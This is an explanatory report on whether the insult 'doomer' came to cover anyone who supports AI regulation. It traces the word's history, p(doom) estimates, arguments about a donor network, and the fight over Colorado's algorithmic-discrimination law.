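# Whether "doomer" came to mean anyone who favors AI regulation

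## What "doomer" meant, and how to tell when its meaning has widened

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a "doomer" is a person who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most speakers intend the word as an insult. It became common in 2023, when well-known scientists began to warn the public about extinction, and it soon entered arguments over legislation. Some supporters of AI regulation fear extinction. Others want to stop employers from using biased hiring software, or to keep a data center out of their county, and may have no opinion about extinction. Determining whether officials, executives and reporters came to call all of these people doomers requires a fairly exact idea of what the word meant at the start and a way to sort later uses.

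### From peak oil to AI

The word "doomer" is centuries older than the AI debate. Merriam-Webster's entry, last updated in July 2025, lists two old senses: a judge who pronounces a sentence, and someone who foretells bad outcomes. Its modern sense is "an extreme pessimist", either in general or about one issue such as AI or the climate, who often thinks nothing can be done.

That modern sense took hold among people who worried about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins a permanent decline. In February 2005 a member of a peak-oil message board sorted fellow posters into optimists, moderates and doomers. The doomers were those who thought it was all over for the human race. A month later another member disputed an author's claim on the board to be a doomer. The member wrote that someone who had written a book and hundreds of posts about the problem was a fighter, because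 nobody who thought all effort was futile would go to that trouble. The AI debate raises the same question of whether a doomer can also be a fighter, since most of the people called doomers there are campaigners.

In 2018 users of 4chan, an anonymous image board, turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who has stopped trying. He was one of a group of mocking characters modeled on "boomer". The climate debate brought the word to a wider public in 2019, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe.

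The AI sense of "doomer" developed around 2022 and 2023. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on AI labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Hostile writers used the existing word "doomer" for people who gave such warnings. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* mocked the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris for warning that AI's "godlike powers" would "master us", and then turned to the pause letter. Some staff of AI-safety organizations in Berkeley also used "doomer" among themselves, without hostility, as shorthand for a recognizable cluster of views.

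Some people used "doomer" loosely from the beginning. *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (April 2023), a post in the newsletter Proof In Progress, called ChatGPT's critics in general "AI doomers" and named Timnit Gebru alongside Yudkowsky. Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, is one of the harshest critics of extinction forecasts. One blogger's carelessness is little evidence of how most people used the word. But because loose uses already existed in 2023, a single one from 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence that the meaning changed. Stronger evidence would be that such uses became frequent, or that people with power adopted them.

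### p(doom), and three beliefs under one name

People who hold the belief often attach a number to it, called p(doom), from the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people count only literal extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate the figure. Each estimate combines one person's hunches about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it pursue human aims, and how well governments will cope.

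Published estimates of the probability of AI doom cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent, Elon Musk around 20 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99 percent. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within a hundred years.

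Even one person's number can depend on the question. Axios gives 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, while Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put him at about 50 percent. Hinton has given two answers himself, more than 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent all things considered. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, noted that people may also mean different things by the number: the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the chance within two centuries, or the chance if someone builds superintelligence. A commenter under King's essay imagined two people who both expect AI to take control away from humanity. They think they disagree about the future because one counts that as doom and answers 90 percent, while the other counts only killing and answers 5 percent.

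So no particular number makes someone a doomer, and speakers have used the word for at least three different beliefs:

- **AI extinction is plausible enough to act on.** People who think this would give something up to reduce the risk. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies, endorsed roughly this view in 2023 by signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.
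- **AI extinction is highly probable.** Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI think humanity will probably fail to prevent it, and that trying is still worthwhile.
- **AI extinction is inevitable.** On this view there is no point in trying. It is common enough among climate doomers to have shaped the dictionary definition, but very few people in the AI debate hold it.

Anyone who drafts bills or lobbies legislators to prevent extinction must think it can still be avoided. The dictionary's doomer, who thinks it inevitable, is therefore close to the opposite of the person a politician attacks as a doomer in a fight over legislation. The original AI sense has to cover people who think extinction "plausible" as well as those who think it "highly probable", which is a very wide range. Rob Bensinger, a writer who has worked at MIRI, proposed finer labels: "AGI-wary" for a p(doom) of about 2 to 20 percent,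 "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80 percent and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) None of the labels caught on.

### The early objection

People the word described objected to it early on, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do the most good using evidence and reason, and some of its donors fund work on AI catastrophe.

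The main complaint was that "doomer" turns a belief into an identity. People can revise a prediction when they see new evidence, but once they are sorted into doomers and non-doomers, revising it looks like switching sides. The objectors added that outsiders had chosen the name, that few of its targets used it for themselves, and that it sounded like "boomer", which was already a put-down. People also disagreed about what it meant. One objector had assumed it applied to those with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, then asked around at a party and heard several other definitions. King argued that once the public thinks of doomers as a single group, one member's bad argument is enough to dismiss everyone in it.

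Defenders of the word on the same forum asked what else they should say. The objectors suggested "AI pessimist", but that would include Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are equally scathing about AI and extinction forecasts. One defender argued that the doomers were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a major political program, that a political movement needs a name, and that this one had not settled on its own. The argument is fair, but it also shows how easily the meaning could shift. Once the word refers to a political program and its funding as well as a forecast, people can easily start using it for anyone who supports part of the program, whatever that person expects AI to do.

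### Belief and policy

Other insults travel with "doomer", and they do not all refer to the same sort of thing:

- A **"decel"**, short for "decelerationist", is someone who wants AI development to slow down. The insult is a favorite of effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants development to go faster.
- A **"safetyist"** is someone who puts AI safety ahead of rapid progress.
- A **"Luddite"** is someone who opposes new technology in general, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

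"Doomer" is the only one of these words that refers to a prediction. "Decel" refers to a policy preference, as does "Luddite" in practice, though "Luddite" fits badly because many people who fear extinction from AI are enthusiastic about almost every other technology. "Safetyist" also refers to a policy priority, but one that makes little sense without some belief in a danger. Name-calling happens in the other direction too. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) borrowed the language of the climate debate for people who play down the risks. Someone who wants an insult for supporters of regulation already has "decel", which is at least roughly accurate. A speaker who uses "doomer" instead is either making a claim about what the target believes or using the word to mean "decel".

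Some of the laws in question are catastrophic-risk laws, which address mass-casualty or loss-of-control harms from the most capable AI models. Others are ordinary AI rules, which address other harms, such as discrimination, deception, harm to children, job loss or the local effects of data centers. Preemption means federal law overriding state law, and in the AI debate it refers to proposals to block or displace state AI laws. A broad preemption proposal would affect both kinds of law, so it can unite opponents who agree on little else.

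Fear of extinction and support for ordinary AI rules can occur in any combination.

| | Supports ordinary AI rules | Opposes ordinary AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes extinction risk seriously** | Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission | Ted Cruz, US senator; Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI |
| **Dismisses extinction risk** | Many AI-ethics researchers | Donald Trump, US president |

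Khan has put her p(doom) at about 15 percent. In April 2023, while she ran the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, she and officials from three other federal agencies pledged to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems.

Cruz called the extinction risk "scary as hell" in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. A year earlier, he had led the Senate push for a moratorium on state AI laws. That remark is weak evidence of a settled belief. Musk is a stronger example because he has stated a p(doom) of around 20 percent, and his company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Growiec and Prettner observe that Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all mentioned rather high estimates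 while continuing to develop AI.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) is the best guide to the researchers who dismiss extinction and still want rules. It compares the stereotype of an "Ethics" camp, concerned with bias and inequality, with that of an "Alignment" camp, concerned with AI that escapes human control. The camps differ in values, academic culture and views of developers' responsibility. Arguably, their root disagreement is over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI, which people in Ethics consider negligible or even impossible for the foreseeable future. But both camps want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals. The paper draws on published writings, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many people hold each mix of views. Bristow and colleagues also warn that there are many more than two camps.

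Trump dismisses the risk of an AI takeover and the need for AI regulation together. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that in September 2026 the president called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Because the table has people in all four cells, neither position implies the other. The two may still go together more often than not, since someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has an obvious reason to distrust AI companies on smaller matters too. A handful of examples cannot show how strong that tendency is, but they do show that we can't infer a person's views on extinction from their support for a hiring law.

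### Three kinds of use

People apply "doomer" for three different reasons. In the **original sense**, they apply it to someone because of what that person believes about extinction or catastrophe. In **use by association**, they apply it to a person, group or rule because of donors, staff or allies shared with people who hold that belief. In the **extended sense**, they apply it to someone for backing AI rules or opposing AI projects, without making any claim about extinction beliefs or associates.

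One sentence can carry all three. Suppose a state senator named Ruiz introduces a bill requiring landlords to tell applicants when software has scored them, and an opponent tells a reporter, "Ruiz is just another doomer."

If an opponent calls Ruiz a doomer and adds, "Ruiz told a town hall that AI will probably wipe us out," the word has its original meaning. Ruiz could answer by showing that this claim about the town hall is false.

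If the opponent adds, "The group that wrote this bill lives on effective altruist money," the opponent is using "doomer" by association. Ruiz's own opinions are then irrelevant, and checking the claim would require looking at the group's accounts.

If the opponent goes on to say, "Ruiz wants a permission slip for every piece of software in this state," the opponent is using "doomer" in its wider sense. The opponent is applying the word only because of the bill, and would have no reason to withdraw it even if Ruiz proved a lifelong indifference to extinction and produced clean financial records.

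The useful test is to ask which fact about the target would oblige the speaker to withdraw the word. Real cases are messier than Ruiz's. If the opponent sincerely but wrongly thinks that Ruiz expects extinction, the opponent is mistaken about Ruiz but is still using the word in its original sense. Use by association can also rest on real connections. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the connections behind that charge may be real. Such a use stretches the word, since it holds people responsible for beliefs that may belong only to their funders, but it is still indirectly tied to extinction.

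Speakers also often call someone a "doomer" without saying why. The target's record and the rest of the speech may then show which sense the speaker meant, but sometimes nothing will. The kind of law the target supports can also help. People who back catastrophic-risk laws usually do worry about catastrophe, so an unexplained "doomer" fits them equally well in the original and extended senses. Ordinary AI rules are much better test cases. If a speaker calls someone a doomer for supporting a discrimination law, and mentions neither extinction nor donors, the original sense is unlikely.

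### Who is speaking

What the word is evidence of also depends on who uses it. An official who says "doomer" shows how someone in government sees the people asking for rules, which may affect what the government does. An industry figure who says it may have a financial stake in the outcome. A reporter who writes it shows what the outlet expects readers to understand by the word, which is good evidence about general usage but poor evidence about any politician.

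A headline's wording is easy to mistake for the words of the person it describes. The headline over Basu's article announces "Trump's war on AI doomers", but in the passages that Basu quotes, Trump's own words are "hoax" and "sick conspiracy". The article is evidence that Axios uses "doomers" for people who warn about AI catastrophe, not that Trump uses the insult. That month, Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", The Next Web reported. The phrase was his own and was aimed at a belief, since he was talking about an extinction warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

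In some examples, the insult comes from one person and the explanation of it from another. Merriam-Webster illustrates its definition with a sentence that Benj Edwards wrote for the technology site Ars Technica in January 2025, about an AI bill from the California legislator Scott Wiener. Edwards wrote that the bill was backed by prominent figures whom critics labeled "AI doomers", and explained that these were people who feared the uncontrolled progression of machine intelligence. He does not name the critics in that sentence. It shows that opponents of the bill used the word and that a reporter in early 2025 still took it in its original sense, but it doesn't show whether the critics meant the same thing by it.

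Headline writers also play with the word. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* applied it to the administration after a new AI model led officials who had scoffed at AI safety to reconsider. A simple count of the word's appearances in the press would include that headline, even though no opponent of regulation was using the word as an insult.

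## Three accounts of how the label is used

People who argue about the word "doomer" usually take one of two views. Some think it has become a catch-all insult for anyone who worries about AI. Others think it is a fair name for a political network because a small group of donors pays for much of the campaign to regulate AI. A third possibility is that "doomer" still refers to people who expect catastrophe, while opponents of ordinary AI rules use other labels to attack those rules.

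### A catch-all insult

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, most plainly stated the view that "doomer" is a catch-all. On June 7, 2026, he complained that the word had become an insult for anyone with a concern about AI. He was replying to a post by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency earlier that year.

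Three years earlier, in April 2023, Marcus himself had asked online whether he counted as a doomer. He doubted that robots would take over the world, but he was very worried that a glut of convincing misinformation would undermine democracy. Techdirt printed one of the replies, which said he was a doomer as long as he stayed out of the real conversation and used populist fearmongering to lobby frightened politicians. That definition describes a style of campaigning and doesn't mention extinction. Opponents of almost any AI bill could say the same of its supporters.

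Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, gave Marcus a different answer. She defined a doomer as someone who invents scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offers no evidence for them, says that AI must be stopped, and asks scared people to fund the chosen few who can stop it. A person had to meet all of these criteria, and Marcus did not. So a broad meaning and a narrow one were both in use in early 2023. Marcus later complained, in effect, that the broad one had prevailed.

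Sacks's other statements that week help explain the complaint. On June 5 he opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half of each AI company, but wrote that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). He blamed the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for ruining public trust with their predictions of massive job loss.

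On June 8, Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported, he said in a television interview that "AI has become the new climate change." In both cases, he argued, people cited an imminent catastrophe to justify government intervention, with very little evidence. He objected to a patchwork of state laws, to forecasts of a "job apocalypse", and to an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He described the general mood as almost a moral panic.

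Someone who supports a state disclosure law and has never thought about extinction could reasonably feel included in that description. But "moral panic" is a different phrase from "doomer". Sacks also said he was open to evidence of real problems, and he described Mythos, an Anthropic model, as being at the level of a cyber weapon.

*The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published the same month in the newsletter The Dossier, is a clearer example of the broad use. It applies "AI doomerism" to Sanders for warning that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade and for proposing a moratorium on new data centers. The article mentions extinction warnings from other people, including the climate writer Bill McKibben, but attributes none to Sanders. The word still has some connection to prediction, since the article's main complaint is that Sanders's jobs forecast is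 wrong. But the predicted harm here is job losses, not extinction, and the article also uses the word against the policies Sanders bases on that forecast.

Taken literally, Marcus's claim is too broad, because Sacks has serious concerns about AI. On a 2025 podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he said the biggest risk was governments using AI to censor people and control what they learn. He compared this to Orwell's *1984* rather than *The Terminator*. In June 2026 he warned that a central government AI would have more total power over people than a central bank's digital currency. Marcus presumably doesn't expect anyone to call Sacks a doomer for these concerns. A more defensible version of the catch-all view is that people use the word for anyone whose concern about AI leads them to want new rules for AI companies.

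### One network of donors

The rival view starts from money. Weiss-Blatt has spent years mapping what she calls the AI existential-risk ecosystem, and Roytburg described the results. Weiss-Blatt documents hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI, or even a moratorium on it. She traces much of their funding to a small circle of donors in effective altruism:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook
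- Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype
- Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX

By Weiss-Blatt's count, these donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most. She concludes that the movement is top-down and has no real grassroots.

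She identified organizations by their subject and traced their money back to its source. Roytburg's article does not explain what qualified an organization for the map, or which years the $1 billion covers. The entries include university labs, nonprofits and blogs, so the "hundreds of groups" are very unequal.

There is also direct evidence of an intention to coordinate. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) points to a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris cofounded. The grant was partly for "messaging cohesion" among people working on existential risk.

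The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* independently reported in April 2026 that wealthy tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade to persuade elite institutions to take the risk from AI seriously. Their grants created a pipeline of people into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The movement had also recently begun to pay for mass publicity. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety since 2025, and its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million.

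Some critics of the donor argument accept these facts. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) agrees that many well-funded groups are trying hard to reach the public about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

These points make a reasonable case for use by association. Journalists write about "Big Oil" and "the gun lobby" without checking what each employee believes. If a few donors who fear extinction pay for much of the campaign to regulate AI, voters have good reason to want a short name for the campaign, and it could reasonably refer to the donors' fear.

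Sacks used the map to make a political accusation. In November 2025, while he still worked for the White House, he cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that this "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. His evidence was polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The headline of Roytburg's article refers to a "plot" to "brainwash" the public, but the article does not quote Sacks using either word.

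In this version of the accusation, members of the public who distrust AI are the doomers' victims rather than doomers themselves. Sacks had made the same argument earlier in 2025, after Barack Obama shared claims about AI and job losses. Sacks described that as part of an influence operation by effective altruist billionaires, although he added that it was fine to be concerned about AI. He could therefore blame doomers for an ordinary worry about jobs without calling the worried person a doomer, and a search for the insult alone would miss this kind of attack.

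Sacks made a narrower accusation of the same type in September 2026. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had warned publicly about extinction, so the original sense of "doomer" would have fitted him regardless of who, if anyone, was behind his resignation.

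Open Philanthropy rejected the description of its work. A spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization believed technology had drastically improved human well-being, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks. This is a fair answer to the charge that the organization hates technology, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's claim about how much of the movement depends on one funder.

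Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. He argued that most people don't share the billionaires' fears about AI and worry instead about cheating, bias and job loss. He added that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people also believe in it.

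### Testing the donor argument

The polling is the weakest part of Sacks's case. China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, and the poll cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of American philanthropy. The timing is also a problem, because the social-media campaign had only just begun by November 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the campaign as a change of strategy after a decade in which donors mostly addressed elites. Elite opinion might have reached the public through the press, but that route is longer and less certain than the one Sacks described.

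If donors had shaped public opinion, we would expect Americans to worry about the danger donors care about most, but they don't seem to. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic has an interest in this result, since it suggests that the movement needs more marketing, but the result agrees with what Adelstein said.

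The $1 billion figure also covers more than persuasion. Weiss-Blatt counted money for studying or mitigating the risk, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Funding research on how to make a model follow instructions is different from campaigning for a law.

Shared funding is a reasonable guide to the beliefs of organizations at the center of the network, but it soon fails further out. ControlAI sponsors videos with titles about AI killing the viewer, so its views are clear even without looking at its funding. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a paid post with ControlAI for one of his channels, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us. If funding were enough to make someone a doomer, OpenAI would also qualify, because it has had research money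 from the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map. Yet OpenAI also backs a super PAC, a type of political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and super PACs with backing from OpenAI, Meta and tech allies of President Trump have labeled the AI safety community "doomers".

Elon Musk further complicates the argument because he fears AI and has funded the best-known group warning about it, but has also opposed an ordinary AI rule. Techdirt reported that he gave $10 million to launch the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in 2021. His company xAI later sued to overturn California's training-data law.

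People can also hold the belief without receiving the money, so a funding map would leave out some of the most committed doomers in the country. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, predicts in its slogans that AI will kill everyone. In a December 2025 article, Weiss-Blatt described it as a loose volunteer group outside the funded ecosystem, with four full-time members and about 15 part-time helpers.

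Shared funding can help explain why a bill got a well-staffed campaign, or why a legislator heard about one danger before another. It doesn't show what the bill's sponsor wanted, much less whether the bill would work. The same caution applies to the other side's money. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives are promoting the "follow the money" story, and Sacks has launched an AI super PAC. That gives readers a reason to check what Sacks says about donors, but it doesn't make his claims false.

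Some of the groups that Weiss-Blatt and Sacks have in mind did work on subjects related to ordinary AI rules. The Future of Life Institute promoted a declaration of AI policy priorities that included "Accountability for AI companies". Labor unions, a conservative think tank and public figures as far apart as Sanders and Steve Bannon endorsed it. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley for people who make online videos, required participants to devote 60 percent of their content during the program to AI's effects on society, and both workplace automation and the risk of catastrophe counted toward that total. Critics can therefore fairly say that the network's work extends to ordinary issues.

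But this is very different from paying for a hiring-discrimination law. Accountability is a broad category, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. The unions had their own reasons to worry about jobs. Roytburg says the groups on the map support strict regulation or moratoriums for *advanced* AI systems, which suggests that most of their work was on catastrophic-risk laws. She mentions no group that focused mainly on discrimination in hiring or housing. The map is therefore good evidence that a few donors back much of the push for catastrophic-risk laws, but poor evidence about the origins of other AI rules.

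People who work on ordinary AI rules do not always welcome the network's money either. Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and inclusion. She complained that the large sums going to the opposing AI camps had polarized the field. Policymakers now either embraced "AI safety" or pushed back against it, she said, when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. If she is right, the dispute over doomers can hurt her cause even if nobody calls her a doomer.

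### Other names for other rules

The third view is that "doomer" still referred to roughly the same people as before, and that people who disliked ordinary AI rules had other words for them. The best support for this view is the word choices of Weiss-Blatt and Sacks, who did much to popularize the donor argument.

Weiss-Blatt uses the term narrowly. Her 2026 review of the documentary lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others who warn of extinction under "AI doomer figures", and lists Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the journalist Karen Hao separately, as voices on AI ethics. She strongly disputes Hao's claim in the film about data centers and water, calling it misleading, but she does not call Hao a doomer. She also cites existing civil rights, consumer protection and employment law as proof that AI is already regulated, so she treats anti-discrimination law as part of the normal legal background,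 whatever she thinks of new laws.

Sacks is less consistent, but he often makes a similar distinction. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he declared on X in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to a forecast by many people who expect AI catastrophe that one model would pull far ahead of its rivals, and he pointed out that five American companies were still competing closely. On the podcast that StationLM transcribes, he attacked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as a step toward "woke AI", and he mocked Europeans for thinking that writing regulations counts as leadership in AI. In January 2026 he used the word "pessimism", saying it could lose America the AI race, according to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026).

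At least one industry executive also used "doomers" in something close to its original sense. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using the suspect's name had written online about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction. Lehane's accusation may have been unfair to peaceful campaigners, but it did not concern the regulation of hiring software or chatbots for children.

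The main difficulty for this view is that speakers can use two insults and still explain both targets in the same way. On the podcast, just after criticizing the discrimination laws, Sacks said that fear-mongering was driving a lot of "these regulations". StationLM's summary of the episode goes further, saying that AI doomerism is replacing climate doomerism as the left's excuse for centralized control. That wording may not be Sacks's, but it shows how easily a listener could merge the two complaints. The Dossier also provides a direct counterexample, since it used "doomerism" for the kind of policy that, on this view, should attract a different insult.

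### Where the accounts disagree

Since all three views allow for some careless uses of the word, they differ mainly over which uses should be common.

| | Catch-all insult | Name for a donor network | Separate insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do speakers apply "doomer" to ordinary AI rules?** | Often, and without giving a reason | Mainly where they can point to the network's money, staff or allies | Rarely; they say "woke" or something else |
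| **Does it reach people who don't expect extinction?** | Yes, including critics of extinction forecasts such as Marcus | Yes, if they take the money or work with those who do | Seldom, and mostly by mistake |

The donor view is harder to test than the others because it is partly a claim about whether the label is fair. A speaker might call a child-safety campaigner a doomer and only later learn that the campaigner had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant would make the label easier to defend, but it could not have been the speaker's reason for using it. The test of the word's meaning is whether speakers mention the connection to the donor when they call someone a doomer.

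It also matters who uses the word. If the broad use appears only in newsletters and online replies, Marcus is right about internet arguments but wrong about politics. The super PACs and Lehane have money and influence, and they use "doomer", but their known targets are in the AI safety community, which is consistent with all three views. To support the catch-all view, we would need evidence of officials or companies using the word against supporters of ordinary rules.

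Sacks was advising the president on AI when he wrote about the Doomer Industrial Complex. By the time Marcus replied to him in June 2026, Sacks had left the government and started a super PAC, so what he said about doomers was no longer evidence of how the White House saw them.

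## Algorithmic-discrimination laws: "doomer" or "woke"?

The Trump administration attacked Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination for months, usually calling it "woke". The law was the first broad one of its kind in the United States, and it had nothing to do with extinction. If officials were calling every supporter of AI regulation a doomer, the word ought to have turned up in this fight too.

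### What the law required of a hiring tool

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. These included decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education and health care. The law called these systems "high-risk", which is easy to misread. The term applied to a simple program that ranked job applications but not to an advanced model that could help someone build a weapon, unless someone also used that model to make one of these decisions.

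Suppose a warehouse company in Denver with 300 employees buys software that scores job applications. Under the law, the software company was the "developer" and the warehouse was the "deployer". Both had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They also had more specific duties:

- Before the warehouse used the software, the developer had to give it a summary of the training data, a list of known limitations, and an account of how it had tested for discrimination.
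- The warehouse had to run a risk-management program and write an impact assessment at least once a year.
- It had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision.
- It had to give rejected applicants the main reasons, including how the software contributed and what data it used. They could correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if technically feasible.
- If either company found that the software had discriminated, it had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days.

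Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they met other conditions.

The most disputed part was the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact". *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) concluded that this appeared to include both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice hurts one protected group more than another.

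Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply to the warehouse. The software isn't given anyone's sex, but it deducts points for employment gaps, and more of the women have taken time off to raise children. It passes 90 men (30 percent) and 54 women (18 percent). Nobody meant to disfavor women, and the difference is not automatically illegal under American employment law, because an employer can usually defend a practice that the job requires. But both companies would have had to look for this sort of problem.

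None of these duties concerned catastrophe. Danger to life came up only in exceptions, such as one that let a company refuse an appeal if the delay might endanger the person appealing. The law's supporters talked about discrimination too. EFF, a digital-rights group, liked the impact assessments because they made companies look for problems before someone complained, and it wanted stronger enforcement. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the law, said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the aim was never to hurt AI, which he called "a great tool". He doesn't sound like someone who expects AI to kill everyone, though after two years of complaints from industry he had a reason to sound friendly.

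### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They tried and failed in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August. On August 28, Polis signed a bill delaying the law until June 30, 2026, as Ray, Argento and colleagues noted. He then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

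While they negotiated, the federal government increased the pressure with a December 2025 executive order that criticized state laws of this type. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reported that xAI argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression. The company also claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Although his company opposed the law, Musk takes extinction risk seriously, so he fits the original sense of "doomer" much better than Rodriguez does.

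The Justice Department (2026) announced on April 24 that it was moving to join the case on xAI's side. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department alleged that the law forced developers to discriminate in order to avoid disparate impact, and that it also allowed them to discriminate for the sake of diversity. The second allegation referred to an exception in the law, which did not count it as discrimination if a company used AI solely to expand its pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

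Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, counted this as the first win for the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. But the order did not rest on the merits. Arnold & Porter explain that enforcement was paused because a new bill was likely to replace the law. No court had decided whether a state may require companies to guard against disparate impact in AI.

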